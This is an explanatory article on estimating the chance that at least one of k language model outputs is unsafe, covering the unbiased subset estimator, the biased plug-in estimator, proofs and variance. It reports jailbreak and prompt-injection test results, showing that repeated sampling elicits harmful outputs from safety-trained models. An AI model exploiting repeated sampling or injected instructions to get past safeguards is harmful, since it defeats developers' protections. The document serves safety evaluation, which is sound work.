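# Estimating the chance that at least one of several AI model outputs is unsafe

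## What is a multi-attempt failure probability?

A multi-attempt failure probability is the chance that a language model produces at least one unsafe output in k attempts to get one. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with fraud or weapons, for example. A tester who sends such a request once will usually see a refusal, but may get a different result by sending it again. A test that takes one output per request therefore does not show how the model behaves when one person keeps asking or when many people ask the same thing.

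The variation comes from how a language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities used for the pick. Temperature 1 leaves them unchanged, and lower values favour the more likely tokens. At temperature 0, also known as greedy decoding, the software always picks the most likely token. At any temperature above 0, a whole output is therefore a random draw from a very large set of possible texts, some of which may be unsafe.

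Lowering the temperature does not remove failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) reports a failure rate of about 5.5% at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1 when Gemma-3N-E4B, a small open model, was sampled repeatedly on safety-related prompts. If the most likely continuation of a prompt is unsafe, greedy decoding (temperature 0) will tend to produce it every time.

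### Prompts, attempts and judges

A *prompt* here is one fixed request to the model. A test uses m prompts, numbered i = 1 to m. An *attempt* is one try at getting an unsafe output, and a *judge* (a person, a classifier or another language model) labels the output safe or unsafe. The attempt scores 1 if the label is "unsafe" and 0 otherwise. The *per-attempt failure probability*, p, is the chance that an attempt on a given prompt scores 1.

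The value of p depends on how the judge defines failure. Broadwater recalculated the failure rates of two models on the same 90 prompts under increasingly broad definitions. When only harmful text counted as failure, Gemma failed 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 1.3%, a ratio of about four. Including outputs that failed to refuse raised the rates to 19.5% and 1.7%, a ratio of about eleven. Including gibberish as well left Gemma's rate unchanged but raised GPT-OSS-20B's to 7.8%, which reduced the ratio to two and a half. Each value of p therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt, sampling settings and judge, rather than to a model alone.

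### From one attempt to k attempts

Suppose the attempts on a prompt are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, and that all have the same p. One attempt comes out safe with probability 1 − p. All k come out safe with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. At least one is unsafe in every other case, so the multi-attempt failure probability, written θ_k, is

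θ_k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| p | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When k × p is well below 1, θ_k is close to k × p, so ten times as many attempts carry roughly ten times the risk. When k × p reaches 1, the probability is about 63%, and it approaches 100% as k increases further. This happens even if the model stays the same. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with p = 0.01, where the probability is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90.

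It is easy to mix up θ_k with the expected *number* of unsafe outputs, which is simply k × p. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, imagine a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day. The probability of at least one is about 63%, since some days bring two or three and others none. (Their footnote puts the probability itself at roughly k × p = 1, an approximation that fails at this size.)

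Independence is an assumption about both the testing and the model. Broadwater adopts it as a practical approximation and warns that shared server conditions could make outputs dependent on one another, which would make error margins calculated from the formula too narrow. If attempts are dependent, θ_k is still the chance that at least one of the k is unsafe, but it may not equal 1 − (1 − p)^k.

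### Ten thousand outputs for each query

How much this matters in practice depends on how many prompts have a small but nonzero p. To measure this, Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained open models the 313 harmful queries of StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark. They used the queries' plain wording, with no jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training). For each query, they generated one greedy output and then 10,000 outputs at temperature 1. StrongREJECT's trained classifier scored each output 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful.

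| Model | Queries with a harmful output: one greedy output | Queries with at least one harmful output: 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful greedy output for one of 313 queries, so a tester might have called it safe. With repeated sampling, it gave at least one harmful output for more than a sixth of them. Repeated sampling can also change how models rank. Llama-3.1-8B at first gives harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after about 1,000 samples per query.

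Both the temperature and the number of outputs changed between the table's greedy and sampled columns, so the greedy column is not θ_1 for the sampled column, and the jump from 1.6% to 74.0% is not purely an effect of sampling more outputs. Errors by the judge are a more serious concern. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe output in 10,000, then with 10,000 outputs per query it would flag about 63% of queries even for a model that never produced an unsafe output. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B is somewhat reassuring. If such errors were spread evenly across queries, the judge's error rate on that model's outputs could not be much above one in 50,000. The rate might still be higher on the other four models' outputs.

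Nguyen and colleagues ran a smaller version, which shows that the result can depend heavily on the judge. They sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2-7B-Chat. With one response per request, neither a keyword check nor a language-model judge found any successes. With 100 responses per request at temperature 0.8, the language-model judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and the keyword check found at least one for all of them. The keyword check counts any text without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

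### Estimand and estimator

Testers cannot compute p directly, because they would have to add up the probabilities of every unsafe text the model could write. Instead, they draw n outputs for a prompt, count the number c that the judge labels unsafe, and base their estimate on n and c.

Statisticians call the unknown quantity, here θ_k, the *estimand*. An *estimator* is a rule that turns data into a guess at the estimand. Because the data are random, the guess is too. Its *expectation* is its average over endless repetitions of the whole test. *Bias* is the difference between that expectation and the estimand. *Variance* measures how widely the guesses scatter, as their average squared distance from their expectation.

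An estimator can have low variance without having low bias, and vice versa. A rule that always answers "50%" has no variance but is useless. A tester can instead make exactly k attempts and record 1 if any is unsafe and 0 otherwise. This rule has no bias, because it gives 1 with probability θ_k by definition, but it is very noisy for a single prompt. With p = 0.01 and k = 100, the true value is 0.63, but the tester records either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.48.

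The sampled column in the table from Angell and colleagues uses this all-or-nothing rule with k = 10,000. Each percentage averages the yes-or-no results for 313 queries, which makes it less noisy than the result for a single query. If the outputs are independent, the standard deviation of each percentage is at most about 2.8 points for that fixed set of queries. A tester who draws more than k outputs can reduce the variance without adding bias by averaging the rule's result over every subset of size k.

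### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Benchmarks contain many prompts, and p differs from one to the next, often by orders of magnitude. Write p_i for the failure probability of prompt i. Three different numbers then go by the name of "the failure rate at k attempts":

- the per-prompt value, 1 − (1 − p_i)^k, which describes one request;
- the averaged value, which is the mean of the per-prompt values over all m prompts;
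- the pooled value, 1 − (1 − p̄)^k, where p̄ is the mean of the p_i.

Take a benchmark in which half the prompts have p = 0 and half have p = 0.2, so that p̄ = 0.1.

| k | Per-prompt value, p = 0 | Per-prompt value, p = 0.2 | Averaged value | Pooled value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 0% | 89.3% | 44.6% | 65.1% |
| 100 | 0% | over 99.9% | 50.0% | over 99.9% |

Half of these prompts can never fail, so the averaged value can never exceed 50%, while the pooled value approaches 100% as k grows. The two values differ because θ_k rises more slowly as p increases. At k = 10, raising p from 0 to 0.1 adds 65 percentage points to θ_k, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only another 24. Prompts with above-average p therefore raise the averaged value less than prompts with below-average p lower it. Because the curve is concave, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the pooled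 value exceeds the averaged value whenever k is at least 2 and the prompts differ in p.

The pooled formula is exactly right if each of the k attempts uses a fresh prompt picked at random from the benchmark, because every attempt then fails with probability p̄. This case is closer to many users asking different things, so the formula gives the wrong probability for one person who asks the same thing k times.

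The gap is large in published results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads while it works. The test covered 110 web-browsing scenarios with ten attempts at each. With the extra safeguards switched off, 29 attempts (2.64%) succeeded against Fable 5.1. At that rate, the pooled formula gives a 23% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so about 26 scenarios should have had a success. Only 10 did, because the successes were clustered, averaging nearly three in each of those scenarios.

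The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on an earlier model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The reported rates could be lower because some targets are harder than others, or because attempts tend to succeed or fail together. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the three percentages alone.

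### Where the measure came from

Counting a problem as solved if any of k tries succeeds became standard in research on programs that write programs. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that turned line-by-line descriptions into C++ code and could compile and test a limited number of candidates for each problem. The paper reports the "success rate at B", the share of problems solved within B trials. A budget of 100 trials raised this rate from about a quarter to 44.7%. The system tried the most probable candidates first rather than drawing them at random, so 1 − (1 − p)^k does not describe its trials.

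*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex models, used the name pass@k and credited the measure to Kulal and colleagues. The k programs were independent samples from a language model, and unit tests checked whether each one was correct. One version, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. The paper also gave the subset formula for estimating pass@k from n ≥ k samples, which evaluators have used widely since.

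Safety researchers already had a measure of the same form. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) gave language models the first halves of sentences from the web, generated 25 continuations of each, and reported how often an automatic classifier rated at least one as toxic. For GPT-3, this happened with 50% of the openings that were not themselves toxic. *Aya Model* (2024), a report on a multilingual model, uses the same measure and notes that it rises with the number of continuations.

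Studies of jailbreaking brought the two lines of work together. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) treats pass@k and ASR@k, where ASR stands for attack success rate, as the same quantity. It uses data from Brown and colleagues (2024) on repeated sampling in mathematics and coding, and from Hughes and colleagues (2024) on repeated jailbreak attempts. In both settings, the value for each prompt is 1 − (1 − p_i)^k, and the headline figure is the average over prompts. The settings differ only in what counts as a "success", which is a correct answer in mathematics and coding and a broken safeguard in jailbreaking.

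The abbreviation ASR has no settled meaning. Nguyen and colleagues use it for the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses it for the share of individual attempts that succeed, and gives the share of scenarios with at least one success under a separate name. Attempts on that model rarely worked in areas such as cyber and influence operations, but an automated search found one that did in most scenarios. The two shares can rank models in opposite orders. In Anthropic's computer-use test, which made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, attempts succeeded twice against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios, and five times against Claude Opus 5, all in the same scenario. Fable 5.1 did better by share of attempts and Opus 5 by share of scenarios, though Anthropic treats the two models as indistinguishable because there were so few successes.

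## How does averaging over subsets estimate it without bias?

Suppose a tester has sampled n = 10 outputs for one prompt, and the judge has labelled c = 2 of them unsafe. The tester wants to estimate θ_3, the chance of at least one unsafe output in three attempts. Applying the all-or-nothing rule to the first three outputs (1 if any is unsafe, otherwise 0) gives an unbiased estimate, but it ignores the other seven and depends on the order of the outputs. Any other three outputs would work just as well, so the subset estimator applies the rule to every possible group of three and averages the results.

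### Counting the safe groups

The number of ways to choose k items from n, ignoring order, is C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!), so ten outputs form 120 groups of three. The tester can find the average score without going through every group. A group scores 0 only if all three of its outputs come from the eight safe ones, and there are C(8, 3) = 56 such groups. The other 64 score 1, so the average is 64/120, or about 0.533.

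The same count works for any n and c, as long as k is no larger than n. Of the C(n, k) groups, C(n − c, k) are entirely safe. The subset estimator is therefore

θ̂_k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where the hat marks an estimate. The plug-in estimator, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 0.488 for the same data.

With k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, the observed failure rate. With no unsafe outputs it gives 0, and with exactly one it gives k/n. If there are fewer than k safe outputs, every group of k must contain an unsafe one, so the estimate is 1. The same n outputs can be used to compute the estimate for every k up to n. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs for each problem and used them to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

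*Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, uses this formula for ASR@k. According to the report, the formula gives the exact chance that a random group of k recorded attempts contains at least one success, and it is also an unbiased estimate of that chance for k fresh attempts if the attempts are independent and share the same p.

### Why the average has no bias

Write X_j for the 0-or-1 score of attempt j. For a group S of k attempts, the all-or-nothing rule gives

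1 − ∏ (1 − X_j), with the product taken over the attempts in S.

The product is 1 when every output in the group is safe and 0 otherwise. If the attempts are independent with the same p, the product's expectation is (1 − p)^k, so the rule's expectation is 1 − (1 − p)^k = θ_k for every group. The expectation of an average is the average of the expectations, even when the values being averaged depend on one another, as they do here because groups share outputs. The average over all C(n, k) groups therefore has expectation θ_k, so it is an unbiased estimate.

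Walder and Karkhanis (2025) prove the result this way in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, as a first step towards training models to succeed at least once in k tries. The argument holds as long as every group of k attempts has the same chance of containing an unsafe output, so it also covers dependent attempts that are exchangeable (shuffling their order doesn't change their joint probabilities).

Chen and colleagues' original proof starts from the count c instead. With independent attempts, c has a binomial distribution: the probability of exactly i unsafe outputs is C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i). The expected share of entirely safe groups is then

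If each of n outputs is independently unsafe with probability p, the expected fraction of size-k subsets that contain no unsafe outputs is Σ [C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] × C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i), summed over the number of unsafe outputs i from 0 to n − k.

The sum stops at n − k because with more unsafe outputs than that, no safe group exists. The next step uses the identity C(n, i) × C(n − i, k) = C(n, k) × C(n − k, i). Both sides count the ways to pick i unsafe outputs and a group of k safe ones; the left side picks the unsafe outputs first and the right side picks the safe group first. Substituting it cancels C(n, k) and leaves

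(1 − p)^k × Σ C(n − k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − k − i).

The remaining sum is the total probability of a binomial distribution for n − k attempts, so it equals 1. The expected share of safe groups is therefore (1 − p)^k, and one minus that is θ_k.

Averaging also reduces the variance. With p = 0.2 and k = 3, the result for a single group of three has a standard deviation of 0.50. Splitting nine of ten outputs into three separate groups and averaging their results lowers it to 0.29, and averaging over all 120 possible groups lowers it to 0.25. This reduction is much smaller than 120 independent results would give, because the groups overlap heavily. Averaging never increases the variance, however, because the covariance between two groups' results cannot exceed the variance of a single result.

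### Why the plug-in estimator understates risk

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k is correct when p is the true failure probability. The plug-in estimator replaces p with the observed rate c/n. Although c/n is an unbiased estimate of p, the plug-in estimator is biased because the formula is nonlinear in p.

The curve g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)^k is concave for k of 2 or more. Jensen's inequality, which puts the pooled value above the averaged value across prompts, therefore also puts the average plug-in estimate below the true value:

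E[g(c/n)] ≤ g(E[c/n]) = g(p) = θ_k

where E stands for expectation. The inequality is strict whenever p lies between 0 and 1 and k is at least 2, so the plug-in estimator is too low on average.

The bias is easiest to see when n equals k. If n = k = 10 and p = 0.1, the true θ_10 is 0.651.

| Unsafe outputs among 10 | Probability | Plug-in estimate | Subset estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 0 | 0 |
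| 1 | 38.7% | 0.651 | 1 |
| 2 | 19.4% | 0.893 | 1 |
| 3 or more | 7.0% | 0.972 or higher | 1 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 0.494 | 0.651 |

The plug-in estimate is right when exactly one output is unsafe, because c/n then equals p. But more than a third of the time, the tester sees no failures and the estimate is 0.651 too low, while it can never be more than 0.349 too high. The subset estimate can only be 0 or 1 in this test, so it is wrong in every run, but it averages to the true value.

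The plug-in estimator's bias shrinks slowly as the sample size n grows. With p = 0.1 and k = 10 as before, the estimator's expected value changes with n as follows.

| Outputs sampled, n | Expected plug-in estimate | Expected subset estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.494 | 0.651 |
| 20 | 0.568 | 0.651 |
| 50 | 0.617 | 0.651 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.651 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.651 |

Chen and colleagues observed in their comparison that the gap remains even when n is more than five times k. They also warned that a model can appear to improve just because the evaluators drew more samples. In safety testing, a model instead looks better when its developer samples fewer outputs, because the estimate of risk is lower.

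The plug-in estimate is still common in safety work. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the plug-in estimate, averaged over queries, as the baseline for predicting attack success, and notes that this baseline matches the approximation in Hughes and colleagues' jailbreaking study.

### Drawing with and without replacement

The plug-in estimator is also an average over groups, but its groups can contain the same output more than once. Each group comes from drawing one of the ten outputs, putting it back, and doing this three times. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible sequences, and 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 of them contain only safe outputs. The other 488 contain at least one unsafe output, so the plug-in estimate is 488/1,000 = 0.488.

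Of the 1,000 sequences, 280 draw some output more than once. A repeat cannot reveal a new failure, so these sequences contain only one or two distinct attempts instead of three. An unsafe output appears in 37% of them, compared with 53% of the sequences without repeats. The plug-in estimator therefore partly measures the risk of fewer than k attempts. In the example with n = k = 10, ten draws with replacement include only 6.5 distinct outputs on average.

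Lee (2025), in the blog post *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4*, gives an example with a wider gap. With three successes in ten samples and k = 5, the plug-in estimate is 0.832 and the subset estimate is 0.917. The bias comes from using a small pool in place of the model and then letting the same output count more than once. Lee instead attributes it to treating draws from a finite pool as independent, but the k future attempts the tester cares about are independent draws from the model rather than the pool.

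Statisticians call an average over all groups without repeats a U-statistic (U for "unbiased") and an average that allows repeats a V-statistic, after Richard von Mises. The function they average is the *kernel*, which here is the all-or-nothing rule. The usual sample variance is a U-statistic. Ferguson (2005), in the lecture notes *U-Statistics*, derives it by taking half the squared difference between two observations as the kernel and averaging over all pairs, which gives the sum of squared deviations from the mean divided by n − 1. If an observation can also pair with itself, those pairs contribute zero, the divisor becomes n, and the estimate is too low on average. The plug-in estimator is too low for the same reason.

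For multi-attempt failure, the subset estimate is never below the plug-in estimate on the same data. The share of safe groups without replacement is a product of k factors, (n − c)/n, (n − c − 1)/(n − 1), and so on, and none of them exceeds (n − c)/n. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) points out the same ordering for the expected best result over several trials when tuning a model's settings. The difference is largest when the group size is close to the sample size.

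*CARM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the V-statistic form to evaluate a method for choosing which sampled responses a model should learn from during reinforcement learning. The researchers drew 16 responses to each problem from the AIME mathematics competitions of 2024 to 2026. Best-of-k is the chance that at least one of k responses is correct, estimated as 1 − (1 − c/16)^k, where c is the number of correct responses. Worst-of-k is the chance that all k are correct, estimated as (c/16)^k. They reported that, for the open model Qwen3.5-9B, their method raised best-of-16 from 88.3% to 91.3% and worst-of-16 from 44.4% to 52.6%, compared with training without this filter.

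Zhang and colleagues state that their best-of-k is not the standard pass@k estimator. The difference matters most at k = 16, where k equals n. A problem with one correct response out of 16 contributes 0.644 to their best-of-16, but would contribute 1 under the subset estimator. A problem with 15 correct responses contributes 0.356 to their worst-of-16, but would contribute 0 if all 16 had to be correct. Their best-of-16 is therefore lower than the share of problems solved at least once in the 16 recorded responses, and their worst-of-16 is higher than the share solved every time. Every training method had 16 responses per problem, so none gained from a larger sample. The bias still depends on p, so it may not cancel exactly between methods with different p.

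### When a biased estimate can be closer

An unbiased estimator can have a larger average squared error than a biased one. With n = k = 10 and p = 0.1, this error is 0.227 for the subset estimator and 0.167 for the plug-in estimator, which is biased but varies less from sample to sample.

*Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) found the same trade-off in tuning experiments. It compared a U-statistic, a V-statistic and a third, more biased estimator of the expected best result. The U-statistic had the largest variance. When the group size equalled the number of trials, using it also led to choosing the worse of two models more often than using either biased estimator. The paper recommended the V-statistic, which had the lowest average squared error and led to the fewest wrong conclusions.

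That recommendation doesn't carry over well to a safety benchmark, which averages over many prompts. Averaging m independent estimates divides their variance by m but leaves a shared bias unchanged. If every prompt had p = 0.1 with n = k = 10, the subset estimator would have the lower average squared error with as few as four prompts. With 100 prompts, its root-mean-square error would be about 0.05, against 0.16 for the plug-in. Real prompts differ in p, so that threshold will vary, but there is little reason to accept the bias in a benchmark with hundreds of prompts. The plug-in's estimates are also too low on average, which makes a model look safer than it is.

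### The least variance among unbiased estimators

θ_k has many other unbiased estimators, including one that uses only the first k outputs. None has a lower variance than the subset estimator when attempts are independent and share the same p.

The general theory dates from the 1940s. Halmos (1946), in *The Theory of Unbiased Estimation*, studied estimators that are unbiased for every distribution in a very broad class. He proved that only one such estimator is symmetric, meaning that it ignores the order of the data, and that this estimator has the least variance. Two years later Hoeffding, in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, named U-statistics and worked out how they behave in large samples.

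Halmos's theorem assumes that the class includes every purely discrete distribution, so it does not by itself cover scores of 0 and 1, which follow a much narrower family with a single unknown, p. Because an estimator for this family has to be unbiased for fewer distributions, another unbiased estimator could in principle have lower variance, but two later theorems rule this out.

c contains all the information in the data about p, because once c is known, every arrangement of the c unsafe outputs among the n positions is equally likely, whatever p is. Statisticians call such a quantity *sufficient*.

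By the Rao–Blackwell theorem, we can improve an unbiased estimator by averaging it over all arrangements of the outputs that have the same c, because c is a sufficient quantity. The expectation stays the same, and the variance cannot increase because averaging removes any scatter due to the order of the outputs. Applying this to the rule that looks at the first k outputs gives the subset estimator, since the chance that the first k outputs are all safe, given c, is C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

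It remains to show that no other starting point could lead to a better result. Suppose two different functions of c were both unbiased for θ_k, and call their difference d(c). Its expectation would have to be zero for every p:

Σ d(c) C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − c) = 0, summed over c from 0 to n.

If we divide this by (1 − p)^n and write r for p/(1 − p), we get a polynomial in r that is zero for every positive r. Its coefficients must therefore all be zero, so d(c) = 0 for every c and the two functions are the same. Statisticians say that c is *complete*. The Lehmann–Scheffé theorem combines this with the averaging step. Averaging any unbiased estimator over arrangements gives the subset estimator, so no unbiased estimator has a lower variance.

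A similar argument explains why n must be at least k. The expectation of any estimate computed from n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. But θ_k = 1 − (1 − p)^k has degree k, so the two cannot agree for every p if n is less than k. Walder and Karkhanis also prove that no unbiased estimator exists in this case. Any estimate for more attempts than the tester sampled must therefore be biased or rely on further assumptions.

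### Computing the estimate

Calculating C(n − c, k) and C(n, k) separately can fail on a computer. With 10,000 outputs per prompt, as in Angell and colleagues' study, C(10,000, 5,000) has more than 3,000 digits, but the standard format for decimal numbers cannot hold a number with more than 309 digits. The ratio always lies between 0 and 1, so cancelling common factors first avoids the problem. Chen and colleagues published a short program that simplifies the expression and multiplies the remaining terms one at a time.

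The ratio has two convenient product forms:

C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = ∏ (n − c − j)/(n − j), for j from 0 to k − 1

C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = ∏ (1 − k/i), for i from n − c + 1 to n

The j form has k factors and the i form has c, so the i form is much quicker to compute when failures are rare. With n = 10,000, c = 2 and k = 1,000, the i form has only two factors, 1 − 1,000/9,999 and 1 − 1,000/10,000. Their product is 0.810, which gives an estimate of 0.190. For the example with ten outputs, the j form gives 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 and the i form gives 6/9 × 7/10. Both products equal 0.467, so the estimate is 1 − 0.467 = 0.533, as before.

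*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds up log(n − c − j) − log(n − j) and takes the exponential of the total. This version needs a separate check for samples with fewer than k safe outputs, because it would otherwise take the logarithm of zero. The products don't need the check, because one of their factors is then exactly zero, making the estimate 1.

The two estimators are easy to confuse, as the guide does in one example. Directly after the subset formula, it gives pass@10 as about 0.94 for 50 passing samples out of 200. The subset formula gives 0.948, while the plug-in gives 0.944. The error makes little difference here because n is twenty times k, but it would matter much more if n were close to k.

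### Graded harm scores

Some judges, such as StrongREJECT's five-level classifier, score how harmful an output is instead of giving a yes-or-no label. Converting these scores to 0s and 1s at a cut-off loses information. A tester who wants to keep it can estimate the expected highest harm score among k attempts.

The method is the same as before, except that the kernel is now the maximum of the k scores. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and call them s_1 to s_n. The score s_i is the highest in a group when the group's other k − 1 members all come from the i − 1 scores below it, which can happen in C(i − 1, k − 1) ways. Averaging over all groups therefore gives

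Σ s_i × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k), summed over i from k to n.

Tied scores can be placed in either order without changing the result. The sum starts at k because the highest-scoring member of a group of k must rank at least k-th from the bottom.

Suppose five outputs have scores of 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the tester wants the expected worst score in two attempts. The outputs form ten pairs, and the weights on the sorted scores are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The estimate is 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.4 = 0.6, compared with a mean score of 0.35 for a single attempt.

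Walder and Karkhanis prove that this estimator is unbiased and cancel the large factors in its weights in the same way. The weight on s_i becomes

k/(n − k + 1) × ∏ (i − j)/(n − j + 1), for j from 1 to k − 1.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both the yes-or-no estimator and the graded one to evaluate trained models. It calls the graded quantity best-of-k because a high score is good in that setting. It also relates the two by showing that, for scores between 0 and 1, the expected maximum equals the probability that at least one of k scores exceeds a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

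If "unsafe" means a score of at least 0.25, three of the five outputs above count as unsafe, and the subset estimate for two attempts is 0.9. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 leaves two unsafe outputs and an estimate of 0.7. At 0.75 and at 1, only one output counts and the estimate is 0.4. The four estimates average 0.6, which matches the weighted sum. With the graded estimate, the tester doesn't have to choose a cut-off, but the estimate treats the judge's scale as a true measure of harm. It counts a rise from 0 to 0.25 as much as one from 0.75 to 1, even if the second is far more serious.

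### The chance that all k attempts are unsafe

A tester may instead want to know how reliably a prompt produces unsafe outputs. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on randomness in jailbreak tests, counts a query as successfully attacked only if all k attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all k succeed is p^k, which falls as k increases, whereas θ_k rises. For a prompt with p = 0.5 and k = 10, the chance of at least one unsafe output is 99.9%, and the chance that all ten are unsafe is 0.1%.

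To estimate p^k without bias, the tester counts the groups made up entirely of unsafe outputs:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With eight unsafe outputs among ten and k = 3, this is 56/120, or 0.467. The plug-in estimate, (c/n)^k, is 0.512. Zhang and colleagues' worst-of-k has the same form, but counts correct answers instead of unsafe outputs. The plug-in estimate is too high on average because x^k is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives the opposite bias from the at-least-once case. Someone using plug-ins for both quantities would therefore, on average, underestimate the chance that an attack works at least once and overestimate the chance that it works every time.

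For graded scores, the corresponding quantity is the expected *lowest* harm score among k attempts. The score s_i is the lowest in a group when the other k − 1 members come from the n − i scores above it, so its weight becomes C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k). For the five scores in the earlier example, the expected lowest score in two attempts is 0.1.

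## How uncertain is the estimate?

The subset estimator is correct on average over many repetitions of a test, but a tester usually runs the test once, and a single estimate can be far from the true value. For example, a tester might sample n = 100 outputs for a prompt with p = 0.01, where the true θ_10 is 0.096.

| Unsafe outputs among 100 | Probability | Estimate of θ_10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 0 |
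| 1 | 37.0% | 0.100 |
| 2 | 18.5% | 0.191 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 0.273 |
| 4 or more | 1.8% | 0.348 or higher |

More than a third of such tests give an estimate of 0, and about a quarter give an estimate of roughly double the true value or more. The estimate's standard deviation is 0.091, almost as large as θ_10.

### The exact variance

The variance of an estimate is its expected square minus the square of its expectation. The subset estimate depends only on c, which has a binomial distribution, so

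Var(θ̂_k) = Σ θ̂_k(c)² C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − c) − θ_k², summed over c from 0 to n.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive this sum and also an equivalent one that makes the source of the variance easier to see. Pick two groups of k outputs at random from the n, and let s be the number of outputs they share. Between them the groups contain 2k − s distinct outputs, so both are entirely safe with probability (1 − p)^(2k − s). For two groups with nothing in common, that probability would be (1 − p)^(2k). The difference is the covariance between the two groups' results, and averaging it over all pairs of groups gives

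Var(θ̂_k) = Σ P(s) × [(1 − p)^(2k − s) − (1 − p)^(2k)], summed over s from 1 to k,

where P(s) = C(k, s) C(n − k, k − s) / C(n, k) is the chance that two random groups share exactly s outputs.

At k = 1, two groups coincide with probability 1/n, and the variance is p(1 − p)/n, the usual formula for an observed rate. At k = n there is only one group, so two draws always share all n outputs. The variance is then (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n), which equals θ_n(1 − θ_n) because the estimate can only be 0 or 1.

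For k far below n there is a simple approximation. Two random groups share k²/n outputs on average, and when p is small each shared output adds about the same amount to the covariance. Multiplying k²/n by the covariance for one shared output gives

Var(θ̂_k) ≈ k² (1 − p)^(2k − 2) × p(1 − p)/n.

The factor k(1 − p)^(k − 1) is the slope of θ_k = 1 − (1 − p)^k with respect to p, so the formula multiplies the error in c/n by that slope. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, prove the same expression for the plug-in estimator in the limit of large n, where the two estimators agree.

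| k (n = 100, p = 0.01) | True θ_k | Exact standard deviation | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 50 | 0.395 | 0.324 | 0.304 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.482 | 0.368 |

When k × p is small, the estimate's standard deviation divided by θ_k is roughly 1/√(np), whatever k is. The relative precision therefore depends on np, the expected number of unsafe outputs in the sample. Reducing the standard deviation to about 10% of θ_k takes about 100 unsafe outputs, which means sampling about 10,000 outputs when p = 0.01.

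*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on text-generating diffusion models, recommends a much smaller sample, with n between 2k and 4k. This range is based on the error in an average over a whole benchmark, taking the worst case over all values of p. For MBPP, a set of 974 short programming problems, the worst-case 95% margin of error is 2.0 percentage points at n = 2k and 1.4 at n = 4k. The rule is reasonable for a benchmark average, but it is nearly useless for deciding whether one particular request is dangerous, because the worst-case standard deviation for a single prompt is about 0.32 at n = 2k and 0.22 at n = 4k.

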